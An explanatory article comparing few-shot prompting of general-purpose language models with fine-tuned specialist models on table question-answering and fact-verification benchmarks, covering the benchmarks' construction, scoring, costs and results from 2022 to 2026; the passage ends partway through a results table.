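# Few-shot prompting versus fine-tuned specialists on table benchmarks, and how to compare them fairly

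## The tasks, the benchmarks and two ways to adapt a language model

Table understanding is a branch of natural language processing in which a program receives a table and a request in ordinary language. The request may be to answer a question about the table, check a statement against it, or write a sentence explaining part of it. Researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are public collections of tables and requests with stored answers. By about 2020, the leading programs on these benchmarks were language models, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text. Their developers had usually trained them further on thousands of examples from the benchmark itself.

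Chen (2022), in *Large Language Models are few(1)-shot Table Reasoners*, tried a method that is much quicker to set up. Given one or two solved examples, GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had released for general use, scored close to some fully fine-tuned systems. Earlier the same year, *UnifiedSKG* (Xie, Wu et al., 2022) had tested GPT-3 and the related model Codex on some of the same benchmarks and found that both performed poorly. Judging between such results requires knowing what the benchmarks contain, how they award points, and what each way of adapting a model involves.

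### One table, three tasks

One of the tables in Chen's paper gives the leading riders of the 1971 Trans-AMA series, a run of motocross races in the United States. Without its columns for team and points, it looks like this:

| Place | Rider | Country | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sylvain Geboers | Belgium | 3 |
| 2 | Adolf Weil | Germany | 2 |
| 3 | Torlief Hansen | Sweden | 0 |
| 4 | Roger De Coster | Belgium | 3 |
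| 5 | Joel Robert | Belgium | 1 |
| 6 | Heikki Mikkola | Finland | 2 |
| 7 | Willy Bauer | Germany | 0 |
| 8 | Gaston Rahier | Belgium | 0 |
| 9 | Pierre Karsmakers | Netherlands | 0 |
| 10 | Dave Bickers | United Kingdom | 0 |

In table question answering with short answers, a question about this table is "total wins by belgian riders?" A program has to find the four rows whose country is Belgium and add up the wins: 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 7. GPT-3 also answered 7, though its written reasoning named only Geboers, De Coster and Robert. It left out Rahier, whose zero wins don't change the sum.

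Fact verification replaces the question with a claim. "Three Belgian riders won at least one round" is true of this table, and "Four Belgian riders won at least one round" is false. The program only has to return one of two labels, so if both are equally common, random guessing gets about half the items right.

Free-form question answering calls for an answer in sentence form. A good answer to "How did the Belgian riders do?" would be "Sylvain Geboers of Belgium won the series, and he, Roger De Coster and Joel Robert took seven wins between them." Many other sentences would be equally good, so this task is harder to score than the others.

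A language model takes in a string of text, so someone has to write the table out as one. Researchers call this linearising the table. Chen's prompts go row by row, with a vertical bar between cells:

```
Place | Rider | Country | Wins
1 | Sylvain Geboers | Belgium | 3
2 | Adolf Weil | Germany | 2
3 | Torlief Hansen | Sweden | 0
```

and so on down to Bickers. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TabFact*, an earlier paper with the same lead author, also tried a wordier form, in which the top row would become something like "row one's place is 1; the rider is Sylvain Geboers; the country is Belgium". They were training BERT, a Google language model that is small by later standards, and for BERT the wording mattered a great deal. With the bare cells strung together it did no better than guessing on true-or-false claims (50.4% right). With the sentence pattern it reached 65.1%.

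The order of the question and the table also matters. Xie and colleagues found that a mid-sized version of T5, another Google model, answered 43.3% of a set of short-answer questions correctly when the question came before the table, and 38.8% when it came after. Long tables are also difficult because a model can accept only a limited amount of text at once. Chen kept the first 22 rows, the first eight columns and the first ten words of each cell to stay within 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This removed everything below row 22, even if it was needed to answer the question.

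### Four benchmarks

Four benchmarks recur in this literature, and all take their tables from Wikipedia. They differ mostly in how people wrote the items and in their scoring rules.

Pasupat and Liang (2015), in *Compositional Semantic Parsing on Semi-Structured Tables*, built WikiTableQuestions, the oldest of the four. They picked tables at random from those with at least eight rows and five columns, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write trivia questions about them. For each question, they gave the worker an instruction meant to make it harder, such as that it should require calculation. Other workers then answered the questions. Pasupat and Liang kept the roughly 69% for which at least two workers agreed on the answer, leaving 22,033 questions on 2,108 tables. Of 200 questions they classified by hand, only 13.5% could be answered with just a lookup. No table in the test set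 appears in the training set, so a system has to handle column names and entries that were not in its training data.

The metric for WikiTableQuestions is exact-match accuracy, the share of questions on which the system's output is identical to the benchmark's reference answer after light normalisation of things like numbers and dates. When the reference answer is a list, the system has to produce the whole list. On the dataset's web page, Pasupat and Liang ask everyone to score with their official evaluator.

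TabFact consists of true and false claims about tables. Chen and colleagues paid workers to write true claims, some simple ones about a single row and some complex ones that bring in several rows through counting, averaging or finding a largest value. Workers then rewrote these into false claims of the same style and length, under a rule against just adding "not", so that a model could not spot the false claims by their wording. This seems to have worked, because a BERT model that saw the claims without the tables got 50.5% right. A final check removed roughly 18% of the true claims and 27% of the false ones. The metric is classification accuracy, the share of claims labeled correctly. On a sample of about 2,000 claims, the majority vote of five people was right 92.1% of the time.

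*FeTaQA* (Nan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2021) collected questions to fit existing answers. It started from ToTTo, a collection that pairs Wikipedia tables with Wikipedia sentences, which earlier annotators had revised until the table supported them. New annotators saw a table with its sentence and wrote a question that the sentence would answer. They could also edit the sentence or the cells. The reference answers are therefore more or less Wikipedia prose, and they average 18.9 words, against 1.7 in WikiTableQuestions. FeTaQA keeps items with similar headers and questions on the same side of the split, so that the test data resembles the training data as little as possible.

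The usual metric for FeTaQA is BLEU, which Chen reports, as do Xie and colleagues. BLEU measures how many of the output's word sequences, one to four words long, also occur in the reference answer, and it penalizes outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 100, and a correct answer can score low if its wording differs from the reference.

FEVEROUS is the most demanding of these benchmarks. For *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) gave annotators a Wikipedia table or four consecutive sentences and asked them to write three claims: one that used only that material, one that also used information from elsewhere, and one that altered an earlier claim, for instance by negating it or swapping a name. A different annotator then searched Wikipedia for evidence, marked the relevant sentences and table cells, and labelled the claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Only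 about 5% of the claims were labelled "not enough information".

The official FEVEROUS score covers both the search for evidence and the verdict. A system gets a point for a claim only if its verdict is right and the evidence it returns, at most five sentences and 25 cells, contains at least one complete set that the annotators marked. Aly and colleagues' baseline scored 18% on the test set. Chen and, separately, Xie and colleagues supply the table and count only the verdict, and their scores run from about 74% to 82%. A FEVEROUS score near 80% in a paper about prompting is therefore for a much easier task than the official one.

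The sizes below come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, except those for WikiTableQuestions, which come from the notes with its data files, SEMPRE's *WikiTableQuestions Dataset* (2016).

| Benchmark | What the system returns | Training items | Test items | Official or usual metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | Short answer | 14,152 | 4,344 | Exact match |
| TabFact | True or false | 92,283 | 12,779 | Classification accuracy |
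| FeTaQA | Sentence | 7,326 | 2,003 | BLEU |
| FEVEROUS | One of three verdicts, with evidence | 71,291 | 7,845 | Verdict and evidence both right |

Each benchmark also has a development set, which researchers use to choose settings before evaluating on the test set. For WikiTableQuestions, the development set is drawn from the training questions. In one of the standard splits, TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 11,321 questions for training and 2,831 for development.

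These collections are old for the field, but researchers still use them. *Chain-of-Query* (2025), a system in which several language-model agents write database queries together, reports results on WikiTableQuestions, TabFact and FeTaQA. However, its WikiTableQuestions test set has 2,273 questions, compared with 4,344 in the original. *TABVERSE* (2026), a benchmark that presents tables in several formats, takes part of its material from WikiTableQuestions, TabFact and FEVEROUS.

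### Pre-training, fine-tuning and few-shot prompting

Both ways of adapting a language model to these tasks start with an already pre-trained model. During pre-training, the model predicts missing words, or the next word, in an enormous amount of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right words slightly more probable. Nobody has to label anything, because the original text contains the right words. The largest GPT-3 model has 175 billion weights. It was trained mainly on web pages and code, with no special collection of tables, though Chen points out that the web pages must have contained a great many.

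A general-purpose model is one that its developer released for many uses and the evaluator has not trained for the task. A specialist model has been trained on table tasks, usually including the training set of the benchmark used to test it. Some specialists first get extra pre-training on tables. *PASTA* (2022), a fact-verification model, was pre-trained on 1.2 million fill-in-the-blank sentences generated from about 20,000 Wikipedia tables before fine-tuning on TabFact.

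Fine-tuning continues to adjust the weights, now using labelled examples of the task. Suppose the motocross question is in the training set. The model receives the question and the linearised table, and assigns some probability to the reference answer, 7. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is about 2.3 if the probability is 10% and about 0.1 if it is 90%. The training program works out how each weight affected the loss, shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it, and moves on to the next batch of examples. Xie and colleagues used batches of 128 items for WikiTableQuestions and TabFact. They allowed between 50 and 200 passes through the data depending on its size, measured the model on the development set every 500 steps, and kept the version that did best. The weights then stay fixed, and the tuned model answers test items without any examples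 in its prompt.

Few-shot prompting, also called in-context learning, does not change the model's weights. The evaluator writes a prompt containing an instruction, a linearised table with a question and its answer, and then the new table and question. The solved example is called a demonstration, and a prompt with one demonstration is "1-shot". The model continues the text, and the evaluator reads the answer from the continuation. In many of Chen's prompts, the demonstration also includes a chain of thought, a line or two of reasoning before the final answer, and the model tends to do the same. The model retains nothing from one item to the next, so every request has to include the demonstrations again.

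The model computes *p*(answer | table, question; *θ*), where *θ* stands for the weights. Fine-tuning changes *θ*, while few-shot prompting leaves *θ* unchanged and adds the demonstrations to the input, alongside the table and the question.

According to Chen, fine-tuned table models need 10,000 to 100,000 labelled examples, while a prompt needs one or two. At TabFact's rates of 9 to 15 cents a claim, writing its 92,283 training claims would cost between $8,000 and $14,000, excluding any checking and assuming false claims cost as much as true ones.

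But a prompted system can use more labelled examples than appear in its prompt. In one of their settings, Xie and colleagues searched the training set for the five examples most similar to each test item and used those as the demonstrations, which requires a large labelled collection even though each prompt contains only five examples. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) used 100 labelled examples to search for better-worded instructions for the Qwen3, Gemma3 and GPT-4o models, also without changing the weights. Anyone who rewrites a prompt by hand until it does well on a development set is also using labels.

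Unlike few-shot prompting, fine-tuning needs computation up front, though not much for a small model. In 2019, Chen and colleagues tuned their 110-million-weight BERT in about three hours on a single graphics card. Xie and colleagues needed memory-saving software for their largest T5 model, which had three billion weights, and ordinary fine-tuning produced a separate full copy of the model for every task. They also tried prefix-tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a small set of added numbers for each task. It was about as accurate but took roughly five to ten times as many training steps.

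Few-shot prompting needs no training, but the model has to process the demonstrations with every request. One of Chen's variants generates five chains of thought per item and takes the most common answer, so the model writes about five times as much. In 2022 the model also had to be large. Chen found that GPT-3 versions with 6.7 billion weights or fewer scored close to chance on TabFact. A model no longer has to be that large. In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification*, Qwen3-8B, with about eight billion weights, got 77.6% of TabFact's complex claims right using a chain of thought and no demonstrations.

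Fine-tuning has a one-time cost *F* for labels and training. Each request then costs *f* with the tuned model, compared with *p* for the prompted model. If *p* is larger than *f*, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after *F*/(*p* − *f*) requests. With $10,000 for labels and training and a difference of one cent per request, the break-even point is a million requests. A company that checks claims all day might reach that number, but a researcher with a few hundred tables will not.

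Access to the model can determine the choice of method before cost becomes a factor. Fine-tuning requires the weights, or a provider willing to train its own copy of the model. Few-shot prompting requires only the ability to send text and get text back, so it may be the only option with a closed model.

### What a match would mean

A prompted model might match a specialist on true-or-false claims but do worse on short answers, where guessing doesn't help. For sentence-long answers, the result may depend on whether they are scored with BLEU or by a human reader. Two systems can also be equally accurate but need very different resources, since one may have needed tens of thousands of labels and the other a far larger model for every request.

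No one can test the claim that few-shot prompting "matches" fine-tuning until the task, the score and the cost are specified. For example, a testable version could say that a named general-purpose model with two demonstrations comes within one percentage point of the accuracy of a named specialist trained on all 92,283 of TabFact's training claims, with both tested on the full test set of 12,779 claims. The comparison would also state the price per claim for each model.

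## The case that one or two demonstrations are enough

Replacing a training set with a short prompt relies on what the model has already read. If GPT-3 learned from the tables in its pre-training text how to find a row, count entries and compare two numbers, it would need a demonstration only to see which task the user has in mind and what an answer should look like. One or two would be enough for that, but they could hardly teach it those skills if it had never learned them.

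The first tests on tables went badly.

### A failed attempt in January 2022

*UnifiedSKG* was mainly about fine-tuning T5, but it also tested GPT-3 and Codex (an OpenAI model trained on program code) by giving them solved examples in the prompt rather than fine-tuning them. For WikiTableQuestions, the solved examples were followed by the linearised table, two vertical bars, an instruction to write an answer to the question, and the words "The answer is:". Whatever the model wrote up to the end of that line was its answer.

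With the five most similar training examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered 32% of the questions correctly and Codex answered 26%. With randomly chosen examples, GPT-3 answered about 29% and Codex 20%. The largest fine-tuned T5 answered 50.7%. On TabFact, every combination of model and examples scored between 49.7% and 51.6%, about the same as guessing, while the fine-tuned T5 scored 84.0%.

Xie and colleagues ran GPT-3 on only 100 items per task to stay within their budget, and its score on WikiTableQuestions with random examples had a standard deviation of nine points over three runs. But noise of that size can't explain a gap of more than 30 points on TabFact. GPT-3 did well on one of the other tasks, describing a database query in English, where it scored 94.0 against 92.7 for the fine-tuned T5. So it could pick up a task and an output format from five examples, but it had trouble when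 it needed to work something out from the contents of a table.

The set-up made the model answer at once on both benchmarks. On TabFact, Xie and colleagues limited the output to four tokens to leave more room for the table. On WikiTableQuestions, they allowed 256 tokens, but the prompt ended by asking for the answer and the output stopped at the first line break. They expected better prompts to raise the scores.

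### One demonstration with the reasoning written out

Nine months later, Chen tried prompts whose demonstrations include explanations. The fact verification prompt starts with an instruction to read a table about the 2008 Clásica de San Sebastián, a Spanish cycling race, and decide whether some claims about it are true. The table lists seven riders and their points. One claim is that three of them got fewer than ten points. The explanation below it lists four such riders, Samuel Sánchez, Stéphane Goubert, Haimar Zubeldia and David Moncoutié, so the claim is false. Another claim, that only two riders got at least 30 points, comes with an explanation of why it is true.

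Chen compared this chain-of-thought prompt with a direct prompt, which has the same tables and answers but no explanations. On TabFact and FEVEROUS only, Chen also tested self-consistency, which takes a vote among five chains of thought, sampled with some randomness so that they differ. For FeTaQA, Chen used only the direct prompt, on the grounds that a sentence-long answer already serves some of the purpose of a chain of thought.

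Most of the experiments used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, and some used Codex. The last column of the table below shows the strongest fine-tuned systems that Chen lists.

| Benchmark | One demonstration, direct answer | One demonstration, chain of thought | Best prompted result | Fine-tuned systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions (exact match) | 24.0 | 44.2 | 48.8 | 48.8 and 52.7 |
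| TabFact (accuracy) | 72.0 | 75.5 | 78.8 | 82.5 and 84.2 |
| FEVEROUS (accuracy of the verdict) | 74.2 | 75.7 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| FeTaQA (BLEU) | 26.9 | not tried | 27.0 | 30.5 |

Codex with two demonstrations and a chain of thought got the best results on WikiTableQuestions and TabFact. GPT-3 with one demonstration and self-consistency was best on FEVEROUS, and GPT-3 with two demonstrations was best on FeTaQA.

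The gain on WikiTableQuestions clearly came from the chain-of-thought explanations. With direct answers, Chen's GPT-3 got 24.0% with one demonstration and 27.3% with two, which is no better than what Xie and colleagues had found. The gain on TabFact is harder to explain. GPT-3 went from about 50% in *UnifiedSKG* to 72.0% in Chen's experiment while still answering directly, so the explanations can't account for it. Chen may have used a better version of the model, since *UnifiedSKG* identifies its GPT-3 only by its 175 billion weights. The wording of the prompt may also have mattered. Neither Chen nor Xie and colleagues ran both prompts on the same model, which would have shown whether the wording made a difference.

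Chen's abstract describes the performance as "even on par with some SoTA models", where SoTA stands for state of the art. The limitations section calls the approach "still far from state-of-the-art performance". There is a reading on which both are true. Codex's 48.8% on WikiTableQuestions equals the score of TAPAS, a Google model from 2020 whose developers pre-trained it on tables before fine-tuning it. But on all four benchmarks a fine-tuned system in Chen's own tables did better, by about four or five percentage points on the first three and 3.5 BLEU points on FeTaQA, and the list for WikiTableQuestions leaves out a system that scored 57.5%. On these scores, the limitations section is the better summary. (Chen's human ratings of FeTaQA answers did favour GPT-3 over the fine-tuned model.)

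The result was still surprising because Codex needed only two solved examples, while TAPAS had needed extra pre-training on tables and then thousands of labelled questions to reach 48.8%. Two examples seem unlikely to teach a model to compare, count and add, so Codex must have been able to do much of this already.

### Why it helps to write out the reasoning

The earlier question about the motocross table was "total wins by belgian riders?" To answer directly, the model has to write "7" straight away. It must find the four Belgian rows, pick out the wins in each and add them up, all without writing down any partial result. With a chain of thought, it first writes "Sylvain Geboers", then the other names, then "3+3+1". For each name, it has to find only one more row. When it reaches the final number, the sum is already written out and it only has to complete it.

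Write *x* for the prompt with its table and question, *r* for a chain of thought and *a* for an answer. The probability that the model ends up with the answer *a* is then

*P*(*a* | *x*) = Σ*ᵣ* *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*a* | *r*, *x*),

where the sum runs over all the chains it could write. Once a chain contains "3+3+1", the second factor is close to one for the answer 7. Nearly all the difficulty is in the first factor, that is, in whether the model writes a good chain. If it overlooks Roger De Coster, it will write "3+1" and answer 4 with just as much confidence.

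Self-consistency roughly finds the answer for which this sum is largest. Suppose that three of five chains list every Belgian who won a round, one omits Joel Robert, and one counts riders instead of wins. The answers are 7, 7, 7, 6 and 4, so 7 wins the vote. Voting helps because the correct chains all agree, while chains with different errors tend to reach different answers.

In Chen's experiments, voting raised GPT-3's accuracy only slightly, from 75.5% to 77.3% on TabFact and from 75.7% to 77.2% on FEVEROUS. If each chain had an independent 75.5% chance of being right on every claim, a majority of five would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was much smaller, so GPT-3 must have got mostly the same claims wrong each time, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the chains share.

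One such mistake might be GPT-3's answer when asked how many countries in a table of film markets had a box office of at least $1 billion. Ten did, but GPT-3 also counted the last row, which was for the whole world, and answered 11. In another case, it was asked when a politician took office and gave the dates he left. More generally, accuracy fell almost steadily as tables grew, and beyond about 1,000 tokens GPT-3 did little better than guessing.

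A correct answer can also come from a faulty reasoning chain, as in the Belgian riders example, where GPT-3 left out a rider who had no wins. Chen read 100 chains that had led to correct answers and judged about 90% of them faithful to the table. This makes it unlikely that most of the correct answers were guesses with justifications made up afterward.

Chain of thought should help most on problems that take several steps, and the scores roughly fit this. The gain was 20 points on WikiTableQuestions, where few questions need just a lookup, and 3.5 points on TabFact, which includes many simple claims about a single row. Guessing hides part of the gain on TabFact, though. If GPT-3 guesses true or false at random whenever it cannot work out a claim, then it worked out 44% of the claims without chain of thought (72.0% accuracy) and 51% with it (75.5%). That gain of seven points is still far less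 than 20.

Newer models show the same benefit. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (Wang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on 2,000 items, a quarter of them from WikiTableQuestions and a quarter from TabFact. Chain of thought raised the accuracy of two general-purpose models by about five points each, to 67.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and 62.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. The larger Qwen3-30B-A3B gained about four points. All three gains were statistically significant.

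Wang and colleagues also measured attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the parts of its input as it computes the next token. With a chain of thought, more of the attention went to the table. This could simply be because the model was copying names from the table, so they measured again, counting only the moment when the model writes its final answer. The chain of thought was still associated with more attention to the table in the early layers of the network, but with slightly less in the middle and later layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that by then the model can use the facts it has already copied into its reasoning. This fits the explanation above that the chain is a place to keep partial results.

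However, one of their findings weakens the case for prompting. Two models with extra training on table tasks gained even more from a chain of thought, between 11 and 13 points. In 2022, Chen could present written reasoning as something prompted models had and fine-tuned table models lacked, but now both can use it.

### More demonstrations and larger models

If a demonstration only has to make the task clear, adding more should not help much. Chen tested this on a sample of 200 items. A second demonstration often helped a little, but going beyond two did not help. Chen guesses that one example is enough to specify the task for a model trained to follow instructions.

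With a sample of 200, each accuracy has a margin of error of six or seven points, and a comparison on the same items has a somewhat smaller one, so a further gain of one or two points could easily have gone unnoticed. The full test sets are better evidence for the effect of a second demonstration. It added 3.3 points to GPT-3's direct answers on WikiTableQuestions and 1.5 points to its chain-of-thought answers. The gains were 1.9 and 0.5 points on TabFact, and about one point or less on FEVEROUS. The second demonstration therefore helped, but far less than including reasoning in the demonstrations, which added 20 points on WikiTableQuestions.

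Performance depended heavily on model size. Chen tested GPT-3 in four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, and on WikiTableQuestions the 6.7-billion-parameter version did only about half as well as the largest. Chen concluded that the ability to reason over tables emerges as models grow, and listed the cost of running such a large model as a limitation of the method.

### Letting the model write programs

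GPT-3 made some mistakes that a simple program would never make. A program counts and adds reliably, however long the table is. But it needs tidy data, and web tables are often untidy. A column of dates may contain a note in one cell, or a list may end with a row of totals. Chen did not expect prompting to replace programs and recommended combining the two, for instance by having a program narrow the table down before the model reads it.

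Several groups were already working on such combinations. In Binder, a system by Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), Codex translates the question into SQL, a language for database queries, and a computer runs the query on the table. For the Belgian riders, the query would be something like this:

```
SELECT SUM(Wins) FROM riders WHERE Country = 'Belgium'
```

According to Chen, Binder has a language model answer the question if the query fails. In Dater, by Ye and colleagues (2023), the model picks out the relevant part of the table and splits a complicated question into simpler ones. In Chain-of-Table, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), the model chooses an operation, such as keeping only certain rows, and receives the changed table before it chooses the next one. With the motocross table, it might first keep the four Belgian riders and then only their names and wins, after which it would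 just need to add up the wins.

These systems still don't change the model's weights, but they involve much more than a prompt with one solved example. Their accuracy also depends heavily on the model. *Rethinking Tabular Data Understanding with Large Language Models* (Liu, Wang and Chen, 2023) lists Binder at 64.6% on WikiTableQuestions with Codex but 55.5% with GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT. Dater reached 65.9% with Codex. The best fine-tuned system in the same list scored 63.3%, so by this measure prompting had caught up on WikiTableQuestions within about a year.

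Liu and colleagues then went considerably further without any demonstrations. They gave GPT-3.5 only instructions and had it answer each question in two ways. In one, it read the table and reasoned step by step in words. In the other, it wrote Python code, ran it on the table and continued from the result, for up to five rounds. With a single attempt per question on a sample of 837 questions, it got 59.5% right in words and 55.9% with Python.

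They also had the model vote over repeated attempts. Ten attempts in words brought the accuracy to 66.4%, ten with Python brought it to 61.4%, and five of each brought it to 73.1%. The mixed vote may have done better because attempts of one kind tend to repeat each other's mistakes, as they did in Chen's experiments. Liu and colleagues looked at 50 wrong answers from each method and found that the methods failed for different reasons. The most common problem was misreading the table in words (42% of the errors) and faulty code with Python (38%). When one method gets a question wrong, the other often gets it right, so a mixed vote can correct some of the errors.

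On the full test set, their system scored 73.6%, ten points above the best fine-tuned system on their list, with no labelled examples in the prompt. To reach that score, they also had GPT-3.5 check whether each table's headings were in the first row or the first column, and transposed the table if necessary. The system makes ten attempts per question, and half of them can involve several rounds of code.

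### General-purpose models in 2025 and 2026

Much of this machinery became less important as the models improved. In *Table-R1*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their own specialists alongside a range of general-purpose models, some of which were reasoning models, trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. Here are the results for several of the general-purpose models, with the best prompted scores from 2022 for comparison.

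| Model | WikiTableQuestions | TabFact | FEVEROUS | FeTaQA (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in Chen | 48.8 | 78.8 | 77.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.8 | 72.2 | 74.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 77.3 | 90.3 | 79.2 | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 85.4 | 91.5 | 80.1 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.9 | 92.4 | 85.8 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 79.6 | 90.8 | 76.0 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 86.5 | 87.7 | 25.1 |

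QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that is not a table specialist, has the highest score on WikiTableQuestions, 85.4%. It has 32 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the largest GPT-3. Even Qwen2.5-7B, with seven billion, scored higher on this benchmark than Codex did in 2022.

Yang and colleagues scored WikiTableQuestions more generously than earlier work did. When an answer failed the exact-match test, they had GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, judge whether it was correct. Some of the gap between 48.8% and 85.4% is therefore due to the scoring, but most of it probably isn't, since Qwen2.5-7B got only 54.8% under the same rule.

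On TabFact there is hardly any room left. DeepSeek-V3 scored 92.4%, about the same as the human score of 92.1%.

These improvements can be credited to reasoning training only on WikiTableQuestions. Yang and colleagues paired each reasoning model with a similar model that lacks the training. On WikiTableQuestions, QwQ-32B beat Qwen2.5-32B by eight points, and DeepSeek-R1 beat DeepSeek-V3 by almost ten. On TabFact, one reasoning model did slightly better than its counterpart and the other slightly worse. On FEVEROUS, DeepSeek-R1 scored almost ten points below DeepSeek-V3 and a little below GPT-3's 2022 result, which Chen obtained on a different selection of claims.

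GPT-4.1's score of 68.0% on WikiTableQuestions is also lower than the 73.6% that Liu and colleagues got from the much weaker GPT-3.5 by combining ten attempts, half of them with code. Combining attempts made more difference than two years of progress in the model. Anyone could do the same with a newer model, so these results are not the limit of what prompting can do. They also come from models released by the spring of 2025, and general-purpose models have become much more capable since then.

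FeTaQA is the exception, because none of the six models reached the BLEU score that GPT-3 had with two demonstrations in 2022. They are very unlikely to all be worse than GPT-3 at explaining a table. BLEU measures overlap with the wording of reference answers, and a more capable model does not necessarily write more like a Wikipedia editor.

### Whether a demonstration still adds anything

The original claim was that one or two solved examples could replace thousands. Liu and colleagues used no examples in 2023, and many newer systems also use none. For short answers and true-or-false claims, a model may now need only a clear instruction.

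But the instruction has to suit the model, and the 2022 practice of always adding a chain of thought does not help every small model. *Efficient Table QA via TableGrid Navigation and Progressive Inference Prompting* (Maurya, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested eight kinds of prompt, all without demonstrations, on 17 models with up to eight billion parameters. On TableBench, whose questions take about six reasoning steps on average, asking for a chain of thought raised the overall score of six of the eleven general-purpose models and lowered that of the other five. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B rose from 20.4% to 33.0%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 43.9% to 41.7%.

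Qwen3-8B did best with a prompt designed by Maurya and colleagues, in which the model analyses the question, carries out an operation on the table, checks the result against the table, and repeats this if necessary. Its score rose to 48.5%, close to the 48.9% they list for ordinary chain-of-thought prompting of Llama-3.1-405B, a model about 50 times as large. When they reworded the prompt without changing its steps, the score dropped to 45.5%. That three-point drop is as large as some of the gaps between prompted and fine-tuned systems in Chen's tables.

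None of these newer experiments tests the same model on the same items with and without demonstrations. Chen's results for one and two demonstrations come closest, but they concern models from 2022. So it is unclear how much a demonstration would help a current reasoning model, or whether it might interfere with its learned reasoning.

Demonstrations probably still help when the benchmark expects a particular style of answer. Maurya and colleagues also tested their prompts on FeTaQA, where they asked for a single sentence, as short as possible. Their best combination of model and prompt scored 19.3 BLEU, compared with 26.9 for GPT-3 with one demonstration. GPT-3 is a far larger model, which may explain some of the gap. But BLEU also penalises short answers, so a model told to keep its answer short will lose points even when the answer is correct. One solved example gives the model a rough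 idea of the expected length.

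## The case that training on the task still wins

Training on thousands of solved examples can teach a model how long answers should be and which conventions the annotators followed, such as how they wrote dates or treated a row of totals. It can also strengthen skills that the model has only in part. The case for fine-tuning is strongest on the benchmarks that supply the training data, where small specialists have repeatedly beaten much larger prompted models. Their record on other tables is weaker, though it improved once researchers began to train the models' reasoning as well as their answers.

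### Selecting cells and imitating a database

In 2022, Codex equalled the WikiTableQuestions score of *TAPAS*, a Google model built by Herzig, Nowak and colleagues (2020). TAPAS selects cells in one column of the table and then returns, counts, adds up or averages them, rather than writing an answer.

TAPAS is a version of BERT with extra information about the table's layout. BERT turns each token into a list of numbers and adds a second list for the token's position in the text. TAPAS adds further lists for the token's row, its column and, for numbers and dates, its rank within the column. The row and column lists let it tell Sylvain Geboers's 3 wins from Torlief Hansen's 3rd place in the motocross table, and the ranks help it answer questions about the largest or latest value.

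The training data contains only questions and final answers. For "total wins by belgian riders?" the stored answer is 7, and nobody has marked the four cells or the need to add them up. To learn from this, the model computes a blurred version of each operation. If *p*꜀ is the probability that cell *c* belongs to the selection and *v*꜀ is the number in it, then

COUNT = Σ *p*꜀,  SUM = Σ *p*꜀*v*꜀,  AVERAGE = SUM / COUNT,

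and the predicted answer is the mean of these three results, weighted by the probability that the model gives each operation.

Suppose the model gives the four Belgian cells in the Wins column a probability of 0.9 each and all other cells zero. Weighted by these probabilities, the sum is 6.3, the count is 3.6 and the average is 1.75. If the model then gives sum a probability of 0.6, count 0.3 and average 0.1, its predicted answer is about 5.0. This is too low, so the next training step shifts probability towards sum and towards the cells that contain wins.

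In this example, 7 is also in the table as Willy Bauer's place, so the stored answer fits both "add up these cells" and "return that cell". Herzig and colleagues use the model's current probabilities to choose which of the two to train on, so an early mistake can reinforce itself.

TAPAS was first pre-trained on 6.2 million Wikipedia tables with some of the words hidden. It was then trained on WikiSQL, a larger collection of table questions, and finally on WikiTableQuestions, where it reached 48.7%, 4.2 points above the previous best. Because its design does not include subtraction, it cannot compute the answer to "How many more wins did Geboers have than Robert?" The design also does not allow it to write a sentence.

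*TAPEX* (Liu, 2021) used a different pre-training exercise. The model receives a table and an SQL query and must output what a database would return. For the query that adds up the Belgian wins, it must produce 7 without running the query. A program can generate millions of such queries and a real database can answer them, so labeling takes almost no human work. TAPEX reached 56.1% on WikiTableQuestions with one million of these exercises and 57.0% with five million. TAPAS had scored less than 49% after 21.3 million pre-training examples. Practice at filtering and adding probably helped more than practice at predicting hidden words, although the two models also produce their answers differently.

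In 2022, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models without the extra layout information or the database exercises. The models read tables and wrote answers as plain text, so one design could handle verdicts, short answers and sentences. The largest did worse than TAPEX on WikiTableQuestions but matched the best specialist in Chen's list on TabFact. After that, most work on specialists started from an ordinary language model.

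### One model for many table tasks

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *TableLlama*, tried to replace the separate specialists with a single one. They started with a seven-billion-weight variant of Meta's Llama 2 and used instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks at once, each with written instructions. Their collection had 2.6 million examples of eight tasks, from sources including TabFact, FeTaQA and HiTab, a benchmark of questions about tables with several levels of headings.

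A test is in-domain if the model trained on examples from the same dataset, and out-of-domain if it did not. Zhang and colleagues ran both kinds, and also tested GPT-4, on 500 items per task to save money. All scores below are accuracies in percent.

| Benchmark | In the training data | Starting model | TableLlama | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | Yes | 15.0 | 64.7 | 48.4 |
| TabFact | Yes | 41.7 | 82.6 | 74.4 |
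| FEVEROUS | No | 29.7 | 73.8 | 71.6 |
| WikiSQL | No | 15.6 | 50.5 | 47.6 |
| HybridQA | No | 23.5 | 39.4 | 58.6 |
| WikiTableQuestions | No | 29.3 | 35.0 | 68.4 |

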